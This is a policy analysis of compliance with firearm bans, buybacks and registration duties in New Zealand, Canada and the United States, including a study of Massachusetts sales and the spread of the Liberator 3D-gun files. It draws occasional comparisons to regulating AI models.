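In the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026), McKee argues that the 2019 and 2020 laws treated licensed owners as villains and failed to reduce crime by unlicensed people. She is a former spokesperson for the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, which represents the people the ban affected most. Testing her claim would require comparable figures on gun crime before and after 2019, and a way to separate the ban's effect from other influences such as gang conflict. In 2020 the Office of the Auditor-General recommended that police evaluate the effect on safety and suggested they use their central record of incidents in which officers encounter guns.

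Police operations show that illegal guns remain available. In one week of October 2026, police arrested 39 people and seized 67 illegal firearms, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). One of the firearms was a Norinco M14, a type of semi-automatic rifle that the 2019 law bans. It may have been in circulation before the ban, but a single recovered rifle doesn't show how many owners kept theirs. Seizures also depend on how hard police look, so a large haul can mean more illegal guns or more searches.

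The same operation recovered 1,489 3D-printed gun parts and 88 other gun parts. This suggests that some people now make parts instead of taking them from the old stock, and no buyback could have stopped them from doing so.

### The register that followed

New Zealand opened a register of all lawfully held firearms on June 24, 2023, and gave licence holders five years to join. They must register sooner in certain cases, such as when they buy or sell a gun, renew their licence or move house. In early 2024, a gun dealer told RNZ (2024) that many owners were delaying as long as possible. Enrolment has since risen steadily (RNZ, 2024; Firearms Safety Authority, 2025; New Zealand Police, *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms*, 2026; Firearms Safety Authority, *Firearms Public Dashboard*, 2026).

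| Date | Licence holders registered | Share of all licence holders | Firearms registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 23,000 | about 10% | more than 100,000 |
| May 2025 | 81,400 | 36% | 400,143 |
| June 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 |
| August 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 |

This compliance rate has a much more reliable denominator than the buyback's because the authority knows how many people hold licences. An inventory of the AI models that companies use would give regulators a similar starting point. But the compliance rate counts people rather than guns, so someone who registers only some of their guns appears to have complied. One man was prosecuted for failing to register firearms after he had registered five others (Inside Government, 2026). Deliberately failing to register a gun carries up to two years in prison or a NZ$20,000 fine.

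The authority reported in 2025 that about 99% of people who registered after one of these events did so on time. That figure excludes people who never registered. Only 28 people had lost their licences at least partly for breaking the register's rules.

The police forecast of 1.1 million registered guns by mid-2028, based on an average of five per licence holder, looks too high. Between June and August 2026, the register gained about 15,200 people but only 32,500 guns, roughly two per person. If the remaining 65,000 licence holders also average about two, the final total will be nearer 850,000. Police may therefore have overestimated the number of guns in 2019, in which case the buyback achieved a higher compliance rate than their high estimates imply. But the shortfall could also be due to owners hiding guns from the register.

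ACT, McKee's party, campaigned to abolish the register, which costs about NZ$8.5 million a year to run. In 2025 a Ministry of Justice review recommended keeping it and found that it would justify its cost by preventing two deaths a year. McKee called that finding "speculative and unsupported by evidence" (RNZ, 2025). The campaign group Gun Control NZ congratulated ministers from the other two governing parties on protecting the register and cited a survey in which almost two thirds of voters supported it (Scoop's *Gun Control NZ Congratulate National And NZ First Cabinet Ministers*).

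Cabinet also decided that buying ammunition would trigger registration from June 24, 2025. McKee had wanted to wait until December 2026 so that trust in the register could improve, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating circumstance*. The requirement for dealers to register all the guns and other arms items they hold was delayed until June 2027.

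A new Arms Act replaced most of the old law on September 23, 2026. The New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026) explains that the Act keeps the register but stops officials from adding information that the regulations do not require. The Act also moves licensing and registration from police to an independent regulator. McKee argues in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that people are more likely to comply with a regulator they trust. The licence holders who have yet to register will provide an early test of this claim, though the 2028 deadline and the ammunition rule will also give them reasons to do so.

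## Canada's ban of 2020 and its delayed buyback

New Zealand began buying back banned guns about ten weeks after its ban. Canada banned about 1,500 gun models in May 2020 but did not invite individual owners to claim compensation until January 2026. By the March 31 deadline, 37,869 owners had declared about 67,000 guns, roughly half the number the government had budgeted for. As of early December 2026, the government had not said how many of those guns it had collected, and an amnesty still protected owners who had kept theirs.

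### From the ban to the buyback

The ban followed a mass shooting in Nova Scotia in April 2020, according to energeticcity.ca's *MP says firearms ban targets legal gun owners* (2026). The federal cabinet imposed it by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. The Canadian Press' *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that it prohibited the use, sale and import of the listed models and their variants, including the AR-15 and Ruger Mini-14 semi-automatic rifles.

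New Zealand defined most of its banned guns by their features, while Canada relied largely on a list of names. Cabinet had to add to the list in December 2024 and March 2025, and the list now has more than 2,500 entries. PolySeSouvient, a gun control group, complains in its *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that new gun models still reach shops before the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, have classified them. If the RCMP later decide that a model should have been prohibited, the guns already sold cannot be traced. The group also objects that the SKS, a semi-automatic rifle used in several recent mass shootings and killings of police officers, remains legal. A list of banned AI models would need similar updating.

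The amnesty was due to end in April 2022, but the government moved the date to October 2023, then to October 2025 and October 2026. In June 2026 it extended the amnesty a fourth time, until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on the ban, which it expects to happen in 2027.

The government compensated businesses first. In the first phase, from November 2024 to April 2025, 190 businesses claimed for 12,195 guns and more than 14,000 parts, and by July the government had paid them C$13.04 million, according to official answers published on openparliament.ca. A second phase, which also covered the later bans, closed on June 4, 2026 with claims for more than 61,900 guns. Dealers had good reason to take part because they could no longer sell this stock in Canada.

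### What the 67,000 declarations represent

The figure of 136,000 guns is a weak denominator for a compliance rate. The Canadian Press (2026) describes it as the number of guns for which the government set aside compensation, almost C$250 million according to CKPGToday's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026). Wilson (2026), writing for the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, an owners' group, says in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* that the official target moved from 136,000 to 151,000 and then to 155,000. As officials completed late cases, declarations rose to 68,717, which is 51% of the lowest target and 44% of the highest.

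Counting people gives a wider range. The government told the Supreme Court that between 3% and 5% of gun owners had owned a firearm banned in 2020. Canada had about 2.2 million licence holders that year, so this would be 66,000 to 110,000 people. The owners who made declarations would be 34% to 57% of that group, or less if many of them declared only guns banned later. The owners challenging the ban refer to hundreds of thousands of affected Canadians. If the number were 200,000, fewer than one in five would have made declarations.

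The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) announced that more than 142,000 guns had been "declared, collected, or destroyed". This total is not directly comparable with the 136,000 target, because slightly over half of the guns came from businesses, which the target did not include.

A declaration is only an application for compensation. According to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026), officials assess the application and tell the owner how to deactivate the gun permanently or book an appointment to hand it in. The owner takes it to the RCMP, a local police force or a mobile collection unit, and the government pays once staff have checked the gun against the declaration. The owner keeps the gun until the appointment, and may change their mind or never get an appointment.

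Some owners could hand in a gun without leaving their cars. Walker (2026), in *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut*, describes a mobile unit outside the RCMP station in Steinbach, Manitoba, that offered this to owners with appointments. Staff expected 95 submissions on the first day. The government let some owners in remote places ship their guns, but some licensed carriers refused to carry the guns, according to *No appeal if Ottawa cuts your gun buyback payment, Public Safety admits*. The article, from the right-wing outlet Rebel News, reports on a government answer to Parliament dated December 4, 2026. The answer also confirmed that owners could not appeal if officials reduced their payment after inspecting the gun.

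### How many guns the government collected

The government has promised a report once operations end but has given no date. Rebel News' *Ottawa won't say how many guns it collected in Waterloo "buyback"* reports that the government, when asked about the Ontario region, gave a collection target instead of a count. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) cites government records in stating that owners surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns, but there is no official total to check this against.

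Payments give a rough indication of how many guns were collected. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* found a C$58.4 million entry in federal spending data, dated September 29–30. The original budget allowed about C$1,800 per gun, so this amount would cover about 32,000 guns, a little under half of those declared and 24% of the 136,000. The number collected is probably higher, because payment follows collection and appointments continued into October. It would also be higher if the average gun cost less than the government assumed.

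The same data show that businesses received at least C$100 million, which brings known compensation to nearly C$160 million. Administrative costs are harder to estimate. The government awarded a C$9.04 million contract for the business programme, or about C$740 per gun if it covered only the first phase and C$120 if it covered both. The Western Standard, another right-wing outlet, puts the cost of the whole programme at C$742 million, but the government has not published final accounts.

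### Provinces and police forces that refused

Criminal law is federal in Canada, but the government planned to rely on agreements with provincial and municipal authorities to collect guns from individuals, according to a government answer on openparliament.ca. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that obstructed the programme, and several police forces elsewhere declined to take part.

Owners in every province could still declare their guns. The table combines the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) with the schedule in its *Firearm collection timeline in Canada* (2026). The rates per resident use rounded population figures.

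| Province | Guns declared | Per 100,000 residents | Scheduled collection in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 27,487 | 170 | June to October |
| British Columbia | 15,600 | 270 | May to September |
| Quebec | 9,801 | 110 | June to September |
| Alberta | 7,334 | 150 | None |
| Manitoba | 2,442 | 160 | June to July |
| Saskatchewan | 1,255 | 100 | None |

Alberta's declaration rate was little more than half British Columbia's, and Saskatchewan's was well below Manitoba's. Provincial opposition may have discouraged owners from declaring their guns. But Quebec had a lower rate than Alberta, even though its public security minister appeared at the programme's launch. Nobody has published the number of banned guns in each province, and differences in gun ownership could explain much of the variation.

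The effect on collection is clearer. Owners in Alberta and Saskatchewan applied to comply and declared about 8,600 guns, one in eight of those declared nationally, but PolySeSouvient reports that the government has not collected them. Without these guns, the programme could collect at most about 60,000 from individuals, 44% of the number budgeted for. The owners could still deactivate their guns at their own expense, export them or give them to the police without payment.

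Provincial opposition did not always block collection. Ontario supported the Supreme Court challenge to the ban, yet its residents declared more guns than those of any other province, and the federal government scheduled collections there. Mobile units could replace some of the missing police help, but they visited a town for only a few days.

The National Police Federation, the union for RCMP officers, has long argued that the buyback diverts staff and money from tackling illegal guns. Many critics add that criminals mostly use guns smuggled from the United States. Internal RCMP reports described in Global News' *Most traced crime guns sourced within Canada, RCMP reports say* weaken this argument, because most of the crime guns that the RCMP traced to an identifiable source in 2023 and 2024 came from within Canada. Domestic crime guns also include handguns and ordinary hunting rifles, so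 the finding does not show that the banned models were a large part of the problem. The RCMP's tracing centre does not collect data on "assault-style" firearms as a category, so its records cannot show whether criminals now use fewer of them.

### Registered and unregistered guns

The government could link only some of the banned guns to their owners. AR-15s had been "restricted" firearms, which owners had to register. Most versions of the Mini-14 were "non-restricted", a class that includes most hunting rifles and shotguns. Parliament ended federal registration for that class in 2012, so officials had a list of licence holders but no record of which ones owned a Mini-14. New Zealand's police also lacked ownership records for most of the guns they had to collect.

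The owner of an unregistered Mini-14 faces the same penalties as the owner of an AR-15, including prosecution and loss of their gun licence, but is much less likely to be found. This difference should affect compliance, as it probably did in Australia.

This expectation cannot be tested with Canada's published declarations, because the government breaks them down only by province. It should be able to publish more detail for registered guns, which the RCMP counts by class in reports such as its *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026). Separate results for AR-15s and Mini-14s would be especially useful, since the two groups faced the same ban, deadline and court case. Quebec has kept its own register of non-restricted guns since 2018. The province had few declarations per resident, but this does not prove that registration failed there, because Quebecers may have owned fewer of the banned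 models.

### The case before the Supreme Court

The government argues that the banned rifles can kill many people quickly and that mass shooters have used them in Canada and abroad. It says that most gun owners never owned one and that thousands of other models remain available for hunting and sport. It considers the buyback a fair way for people who bought their guns lawfully to comply.

Canadian law forbids cabinet to ban a gun by regulation if cabinet considers it "reasonable for use in Canada for hunting or sporting purposes". Those challenging the 2020 ban in court say that people did use these guns for hunting and sport, and that the lower courts failed to consider this. They also object that law-abiding people found themselves "overnight in possession of prohibited property". The Federal Court rejected the challenge in 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously did the same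 in 2025. Chief Justice Yves de Montigny accepted that banning a rifle designed for hunting might make no sense to a hunter, but held that cabinet could weigh public safety when deciding what was reasonable.

Some owners worry more about future bans than about this one. *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban* (Bulowski, 2026) reports that Darrel Nasogaluak, a board member of a hunters' committee in the Northwest Territories, did not think the ban had directly affected hunters in his community. He feared that the government would keep adding guns without proper consultation and eventually ban the rifles people there use for harvesting. According to a federal record quoted by Blacklock's Reporter, most owners did not see themselves or their peers as a major factor in gun crime. Owners with that view have little reason to think that surrendering a rifle will make anyone safer.

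The Supreme Court heard the case on November 9 and 10, 2026, and reserved judgment, according to its docket for *Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, et al. v. Attorney General of Canada*. The appeal concerns only the 2020 ban, but a lawyer for one of the groups supporting the challenge told Bulowski that the later bans would probably be invalid too if the Court struck it down.

### What the delay did to compliance

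Australia opened its buyback less than five months after agreeing its ban. Individual owners in Canada waited more than five and a half years for theirs. In that time they could not lawfully use or sell most of the banned guns, but they did not have to give them up. Each extension of the amnesty gave them more reason to expect another. The delay also gave opponents time to take their case through three levels of court, and provinces time to pass laws against the programme.

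On March 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal, twelve days before the declaration period closed. On March 27 the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights published a page calling on owners to withdraw. The coalition reported 51,000 declarations, so about 16,000 more came in around the final days. Some owners evidently preferred to secure a payment despite the court case, though nobody knows how many others decided to wait.

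Waiting can make sense for an owner who values a gun above the official price. Suppose the government offers C$1,800 for a rifle that its owner would not sell for less than C$3,000, and the owner expects to surrender it without compensation if the ban survives. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of the court striking down the ban is above 60%. A much smaller chance is enough if the owner also expects another buyback or little enforcement, and repeated extensions encourage both expectations.

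It is impossible to say how much of the shortfall the delay caused, because Canada's programme also differed from Australia's in lacking provincial support, and a faster programme might have met the same resistance. The delay did, however, separate the offer of payment from the deadline to comply. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said on October 27 that the buyback was nearing its end, while the amnesty will last well into 2027 if the court takes as long as expected. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) reports that Rod Giltaca, president of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, expected no further compensation. If the court upholds the ban, the government will have to persuade the most reluctant owners to give up their guns without payment. Those owners may keep their rifles if the court strikes down the ban, although others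 have already handed theirs over for destruction.

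## Bans and registration duties in the United States

Unlike Australia, New Zealand and Canada, American governments have mostly not offered owners money for banned guns. Several states banned sales of "assault weapons", a legal category made up largely of semi-automatic rifles with military-style features, but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. Two federal rules required owners of certain gun accessories to destroy, remove or register them. Recorded compliance was low. By the best-known estimate, New Yorkers registered about 4% of the guns their state's law covered. Such rates count only registrations and surrenders, so they leave out owners who obeyed by altering a gun or moving it to another state.

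### New York and Connecticut

New York passed the SAFE Act in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The Act banned semi-automatic guns with a detachable magazine and one military-style feature, such as a folding stock. The earlier law had required two such features. People who already owned these guns had until April 15, 2014 to register with the State Police. James Jacobs, a law professor at New York University, wrote in CityLand, a New York legal publication, that registered owners could keep their guns for life but could not sell or bequeath them to another New Yorker.

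New York withheld the number of registrations until a court ordered its release in 2015. *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (The Trace, 2015) reports that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns. The compliance rate is usually calculated from an estimate of one million by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, but reports disagree about whether that estimate counts guns or owners. *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (Smith, 2016) divides the number of registered guns by a million guns, which gives the 4% rate. The Trace divides the number of people who registered by a million owners, which gives 2%.

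NRA-ILA (2014), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, also refers to a million owners. It quotes the trade association as saying its estimates draw on surveys, purchases, background checks and private sales, which is too little detail to check the calculation. The trade association also doubted that registration could ever work, and a high estimate supports that view. Jacobs was also a critic of the law, but his guess that perhaps 10% of owners had registered would mean about 240,000 owners in total, less than a quarter of the trade association's figure.

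Some owners who did not register their guns were obeying the law, because retailers sold devices that made a banned gun legal by fixing its detachable magazine in place. Manufacturers also introduced rifles that worked the same way as the banned ones but looked different enough to fall outside the ban's definition. Full registration would therefore not have stopped New Yorkers from buying equivalent guns.

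Police rarely enforced the duty to register. Campbell, a reporter in Albany, analysed state data up to January 2016 and found that 31 people had been charged with possessing an unregistered assault weapon and eight with failing to register. Police and prosecutors had brought 7,442 charges under the Act by then, but about four fifths were for illegally possessing a firearm, typically an unloaded handgun, which was already a crime. Most of the charges were in New York City.

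Upstate, 52 of the state's 62 counties passed resolutions against the Act. Sheriffs in two rural counties said they made few arrests because residents obeyed the law (Clark, 2017, *Disproportionate share of SAFE Act arrests made in New York City*). The sheriff of Ulster County, however, told Smith that 463 registrations sounded very low for a rural county with so many gun enthusiasts, and that his officers were not looking for violations.

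Connecticut passed a similar law in April 2013, with a registration deadline at the end of that year. *One Year Later, Historic Gun Violence Prevention Bill Is Making Connecticut Safer* (Connecticut governor's office, 2014) reports 50,242 applications to register guns. *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014) gives two ways of estimating how many guns had to be registered. The lower estimate starts from 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998 and assumes that a quarter of them bought an AR-15, the best-selling type of banned rifle. This gives 115,000 guns and a compliance rate of 44%, but it leaves out private sales and other banned types. The higher estimate is 372,000, the trade association's 2011 figure for rifles with high-capacity magazines, which gives a compliance rate of 14%.

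The association estimated that Connecticut had 350,000 affected owners. It says it used the same criteria for both states, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone. By its figures, Connecticut's rate was about three times New York's. One possible reason is that Connecticut could compare its background-check records with its registrations. Mike Lawlor, the state's top criminal justice official, told Haar that police could send a letter to people who had bought a rifle but not registered it.

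Failing to register was a felony, but Lawlor ruled out an aggressive search. The state accepted late applications for 160 weapons and 398 magazines, according to CT Mirror (2014). More than 200 other late applicants received rejection letters telling them to disable the item, sell it to a dealer or take it out of the state (The Day's *Didn't get that assault rifle registered in time?*). The state knew about these people because they had tried to comply, and it did nothing about owners who had never applied.

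In Connecticut Public's *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It* (2014), Lawlor defended the law on other grounds, saying that it aimed to reduce the number of these weapons in circulation and that this would happen over time because nobody could legally buy or sell them in the state. A gun dealer who thought the law pointless told the same reporter that a practical reason to register was that he could not take an unregistered rifle out of the house to shoot it.

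### Illinois

Illinois passed its ban in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park. Owners could keep their guns if they filed a free online declaration before January 1, 2024. The Illinois State Police did not open the website until October 2023 and finished the rules on which guns and accessories were covered only after the deadline.

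The Center Square's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline* reports that 29,357 people had declared 68,992 guns by the Illinois deadline, and that nearly half of those people did so in the final week. The 1.2% is a share of all 2.4 million licensed gun owners, most of whom probably owned nothing the law covered, so it is not a compliance rate. The 20% sometimes quoted for Australia is not a compliance rate either.

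NPR Illinois' *After Illinois banned assault weapons, rural gun owners registered very few* (2024) cites a national poll in which 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15. If that share held in Illinois, about 480,000 people there owned one, and 6% of them registered on time. In the Washington Examiner's *Illinois' gun ban registry compliance low 'no matter how you slice it'*, a dealers' group gives a similar estimate of 4% to 8%. The national share may be too high for Illinois because Cook County, home to almost a third of the state's licence holders, had banned these guns years earlier. Excluding the county from the counts of both owners and registrations raises the rate only to 7%.

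The police kept the website open, and about 6,200 more people registered in January. Late registration carried no separate penalty, but it meant admitting to having had an illegal gun. In NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024), one dealer said he would not register. He also sold a bolt that turned an AR-15 into a legal, manually loaded rifle. Customers could remove the bolt if a court overturned the ban. Other owners moved their guns out of the state and so had nothing to declare, as the Illinois State Police's *Protect Illinois Communities Act, Regulation on Assault Weapons* confirms.

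More than 80 county sheriffs said they would not enforce the law. The Cook County sheriff's office supported it, but said officers could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime, and that warrants for such searches were very hard to get. Since November 2023, an officer who checks a gun licence has been able to see whether its holder filed a declaration (Illinois State Police's *PICA Affidavit Endorsement Added to FOID Status Response* (2023)). This makes an offence easy to prove once an officer has found the gun, but does little to help officers find it.

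### Bump stocks and pistol braces

A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman using these devices killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms agency (ATF) reclassified bump stocks as machine guns. Its December 2018 rule gave owners until March 26, 2019 to destroy them or surrender them without compensation. ATF estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. The Washington Times reported in 2019 that owners had surrendered 582.

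That is at most 0.2% of the devices sold, but owners could also destroy a bump stock at home and leave no record, so the compliance rate is unknown. One retailer, RW Arms, turned over 60,000 unsold bump stocks for destruction, about a hundred times as many as all individual owners turned over. A business with that much banned stock had far more to lose by ignoring the rule than someone with one device.

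Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, surrendered two bump stocks and then sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3, holding that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun under federal law. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) therefore had no power to ban bump stocks, but some owners had already destroyed theirs to comply.

The pistol-brace rule of January 2023 had a similar outcome. A brace attaches to the back of a large pistol and steadies it against the forearm, though many people hold it against the shoulder like a rifle stock. ATF decided that most pistols with a brace were short-barrelled rifles, which a 1934 federal law requires owners to register. It waived the $200 tax for people who applied to register by May 31, 2023, and received 255,162 applications. Owners could also remove the brace or fit a longer barrel, and again nobody counted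 how many did.

ATF estimated that there were about three million pistol braces, while the Congressional Research Service had suggested 10 to 40 million. Shortly before the deadline, federal courts blocked enforcement of the rule against members of several gun-rights groups, so some of the estimated braces belonged to people who no longer had to comply. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in June 2024.

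| Items or people counted | Recorded as complying | Estimated total | Source of the total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York guns | 44,485 | 1 million | Trade association | 4% |
| New York owners | 23,847 | 1 million | Trade association | 2% |
| Connecticut guns | 50,242 | 115,000 | Background checks | 44% |
| Connecticut guns | 50,242 | 372,000 | Trade association | 14% |
| Illinois owners, by the deadline | 29,357 | 480,000 | National poll | 6% |
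| Bump stocks surrendered by owners | 582 | 280,000–520,000 | ATF | 0.1–0.2% |
| Pistol braces | 255,162 | 3 million | ATF | 9% |
| Pistol braces | 255,162 | 10–40 million | Congressional Research Service | 1–3% |

### Buying ahead of a ban in Massachusetts

The most detailed American evidence concerns new sales. Massachusetts banned assault weapons in 1998, naming particular models and their "copies or duplicates" without defining that phrase. Manufacturers sold slightly altered versions for years. On July 20, 2016, the state's attorney general issued an Enforcement Notice that counted a gun as a copy if its working parts were substantially similar to those of a banned model, or if the two could use the same receiver, the central part of the gun. The notice immediately brought many popular rifles under the ban. It applied only to new sales, and the attorney general asked dealers to comply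 voluntarily.

*Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?* (Balakrishna and Wilbur, University of California, San Diego, 2021) studied the effect using sales records from Massachusetts, where dealers must report every sale to the state. Through a public records request, the researchers obtained records of 954,015 sales from January 2006 to April 2018. Each record listed the date, dealer, make, model and an anonymous code for the buyer.

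The records did not show which rifles the law banned. Three research assistants independently checked the 98 best-selling entries for 2016 against the legal definition, and the researchers counted a rifle as banned only if all three agreed. They then used text-matching software and manual checks to find the same models under other spellings. They classified 25% of the year's rifle sales as banned and 12% as legal. Another 18% were ambiguous, often because dealers had not recorded the exact version, and 46% were rarer models that they did not classify.

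Balakrishna and Wilbur estimated what sales would have been without the notice by fitting a statistical model to daily sales before it. The model predicted each day's sales from the previous 28 days, the season, the long-term trend and the number of gun licences recently issued. Licences were useful because they normally took 35 to 40 days to process, so those issued in the weeks after the surprise announcement could not have been a response to it. In a test on the ten days before the notice, the model predicted 13.8% too few sales overall, a modest error compared with the effects that followed.

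In the first five days, people bought 1,349 more of the banned rifles than predicted, an increase of 560%. Most of the extra sales were on the day of the announcement. Sales of rifles that were clearly legal rose by only 37, so buyers mainly wanted the guns they expected to become unavailable. Over the next three weeks, sales of banned rifles were 211 (58%) below the prediction.

At that pace, the later fall would have taken about 19 weeks to offset the initial surge. Balakrishna and Wilbur give 6.4 weeks, but they appear to have divided the surge by the three-week fall as if it were the fall for one week. The notice therefore increased the number of these rifles in private hands for several months before it could reduce that number.

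Buyers with an earlier recorded gun purchase accounted for 97.5% of the surge in sales of banned rifles. Most of them bought one or two, although 31 people bought at least five each, and one bought 27. Those 31 may have hoped to resell at a profit. According to earlier research that Balakrishna and Wilbur summarise, the federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 prompted similar behaviour. Production surged just before that ban, and prices rose just after it, then returned to their old level within a few years. An announced ban on an AI model would likewise give users a reason to save a copy, which they could do in minutes.

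In 2017, sales of banned rifles were 66% lower than in 2015, and sales in the first half of 2017 were 64% lower than in the first half of 2016. Sales of other guns held steady or rose, so a general slump does not explain the fall. Some of it may reflect people who had bought early, and without a comparison group, the researchers could not attribute the whole decline to the notice. They regard the measured decline as an upper limit on the true effect, because dealers may have stopped recording illegal sales.

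Many dealers did record these sales. In *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans* (Clark, 2022), Wilbur points out that the sellers were reporting their own violations to the state government. A few of the sales may have been legal, since the attorney general later said the notice did not cover certain rifles that gun shops had sued over. The researchers found no sign that enforcement increased alongside the notice. An earlier version of the paper, *How the Massachusetts Assault Weapons Ban Enforcement Notice Changed Firearm Sales* (2021), shows how the same data could identify the dealers who broke the rules.

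Massachusetts cut recorded rifle sales by about two thirds without paying anyone, searching a home or passing a new law. It could do this because the sales went through dealers who needed a state license to trade. Ten dealers made 39% of rifle sales in the days before the notice, so checking a few shops would have covered much of the market. This control did not extend to rifles that people already owned, including those they had just rushed to buy.

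### Why so few owners complied

Registration was also low under earlier laws. In 1990 Californians registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 guns by the deadline. A year after New Jersey made it a felony to possess an unregistered assault weapon, owners had registered or handed in 2,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 300,000.

The lack of payment probably matters more for surrender than for registration. Swearer cites an investigation that found no case of a New Jersey owner handing a banned high-capacity magazine to the authorities. Owners who surrender a magazine without payment lose its full value, whereas registration in Illinois was free and owners kept their guns. New Zealand also pays owners nothing to register, yet most licence holders had joined its register almost two years before the final deadline.

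Owners who ignored the American laws ran little risk. If Jacobs was right that about a tenth of New York's owners registered, roughly 215,000 did not, and the 31 people charged with possessing an unregistered weapon by January 2016 would be about one in 7,000 of them. Adam Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares gun registration to asking marijuana smokers to register, since many will assume they won't be caught. New Zealand's owners have to register when they renew a licence or buy ammunition, but an American owner who stored a rifle at home and never sold it might not deal with the authorities about it for decades.

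Distrust of registers made this choice easier. GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) reports that critics of the SAFE Act saw registration as the first step towards confiscation. The fear has some basis, since Australia, New Zealand and Canada all had registers that included guns they later banned. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1221* (2025), a bill introduced by a senator, would make police destroy every declaration if the courts overturned the state's law. The original law did not include this guarantee, which might have encouraged some owners to register.

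Owners who expect the courts to strike down a ban have little reason to register their weapons first, especially after the bump-stock and brace rules collapsed. A federal judge struck down the Illinois law in 2024, and an appeals court reversed that decision 2–1 in July 2026 (NPR Illinois, *Appeals court upholds Illinois' ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*, 2026). The US Supreme Court has since heard challenges to similar bans in Connecticut and Cook County. The justices appeared closely divided on December 2, 2026, and their ruling could affect about a dozen states (CBS News, *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh had already written that there was "a strong argument" that AR-15s are in common use by law-abiding citizens, a test the Court uses to decide which weapons the Constitution protects (Duke Center for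 Firearms Law, *Cert Alert*, 2026).

The effect of sheriffs' refusal to enforce the laws is harder to isolate. Jacobs and Zoe Fuhr argue that sheriffs' public statements probably encouraged New Yorkers not to register, according to NYU Law's *Missing the Target*. County figures from Illinois only partly support this. White County, where the sheriff promised not to check, had one of the lowest registration rates, at 0.5% of licensed owners, but Kendall County had one of the highest, at 1.7%, although its sheriff also criticised the law. No county exceeded 1.8%. Even if only one in ten licensed owners had a banned gun, more than four fifths of those affected in the county with the highest rate would have missed the deadline.

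Some owners did not know about the duty. The Illinois dealer who sold the replacement bolts complained that the state could have written to every licence holder but did not. Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who forced New York to publish its figures, rejects ignorance as an explanation there and calls the low numbers mass civil disobedience.

The low risk of being caught is the best supported of these explanations, because it applied in every state and to owners with very different views of the law. Massachusetts fits this explanation slightly less well, because dealers there kept selling banned rifles while sending the state a record of each sale. Since the state had this evidence, the dealers must have either expected it not to act or not realised that the sales were illegal.

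## Restrictions on copyable files: printable gun designs and pirated films

Police can destroy a surrendered rifle, but deleting a file leaves all the other copies. Governments have tried to restrict copyable files on a large scale at least twice, with designs for 3D-printed guns and with pirated films. In 2013 the US government got a set of gun designs removed from the website that first published them, but they reappeared elsewhere within a day. Pirated films have also stayed online, but several studies find that closing or blocking pirate sites moved some viewers to paid services, raising lawful viewing or revenue by an estimated 3% to 12%.

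### The Liberator files

On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable single-shot handgun. Three days later, the State Department demanded that it remove them and the files for nine other gun components. As UNC School of Law's *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains, the department argued that the files were "technical data" about restricted weapons and that sharing them publicly violated arms export law. The demand went to one publisher and did not forbid Americans to keep a copy.

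Defense Distributed removed the files on May 9. It had counted more than 100,000 downloads in the first two days, before the letter arrived. *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay (Update)* (Macpherson, 2013) reported that the files were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, by May 10. Popular Science (2013) reported that many of the earlier downloads had gone through Mega, a hosting service in New Zealand. The Pirate Bay told reporters that it had never removed anything under outside pressure and never would. Wilson said he would clear his own servers, but that removing the data from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard" (Smithsonian Magazine).

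The only party that received the demand complied in full, but the files were still easy to get. It is much less clear how many people used them. As with AI models, download counts do not show this, and someone who has the file still has to make the gun.

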